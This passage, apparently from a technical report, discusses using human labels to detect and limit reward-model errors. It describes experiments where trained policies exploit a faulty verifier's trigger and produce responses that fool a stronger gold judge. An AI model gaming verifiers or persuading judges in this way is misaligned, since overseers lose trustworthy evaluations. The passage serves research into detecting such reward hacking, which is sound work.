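New human labels on the current policy's responses can reveal errors that every reward model shares. A developer can score many responses with a reward model, have people label a random subset on the same scale, and correct the average score by the average difference, as the doubly robust estimator does. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting an average error of 0.05 takes about 500 labels at a 5% significance level and 80% power. A random sample can miss a rare but serious error, so finding one may still require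 a targeted search.

Correct labels can also limit the damage during training if they are frequent enough. When Egashira and colleagues used an exact check at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued mostly just learned more slowly. To prevent collapse, they had to use the exact check at every second step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with right answers, so the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1.

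Labels are only as reliable as the judge who provides them. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained with reasoning models as judges. The policies' responses also fooled the stronger "gold" judge used to check them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Human labellers may be fooled in the same way when they cannot verify an answer and must judge it by how convincing it sounds.
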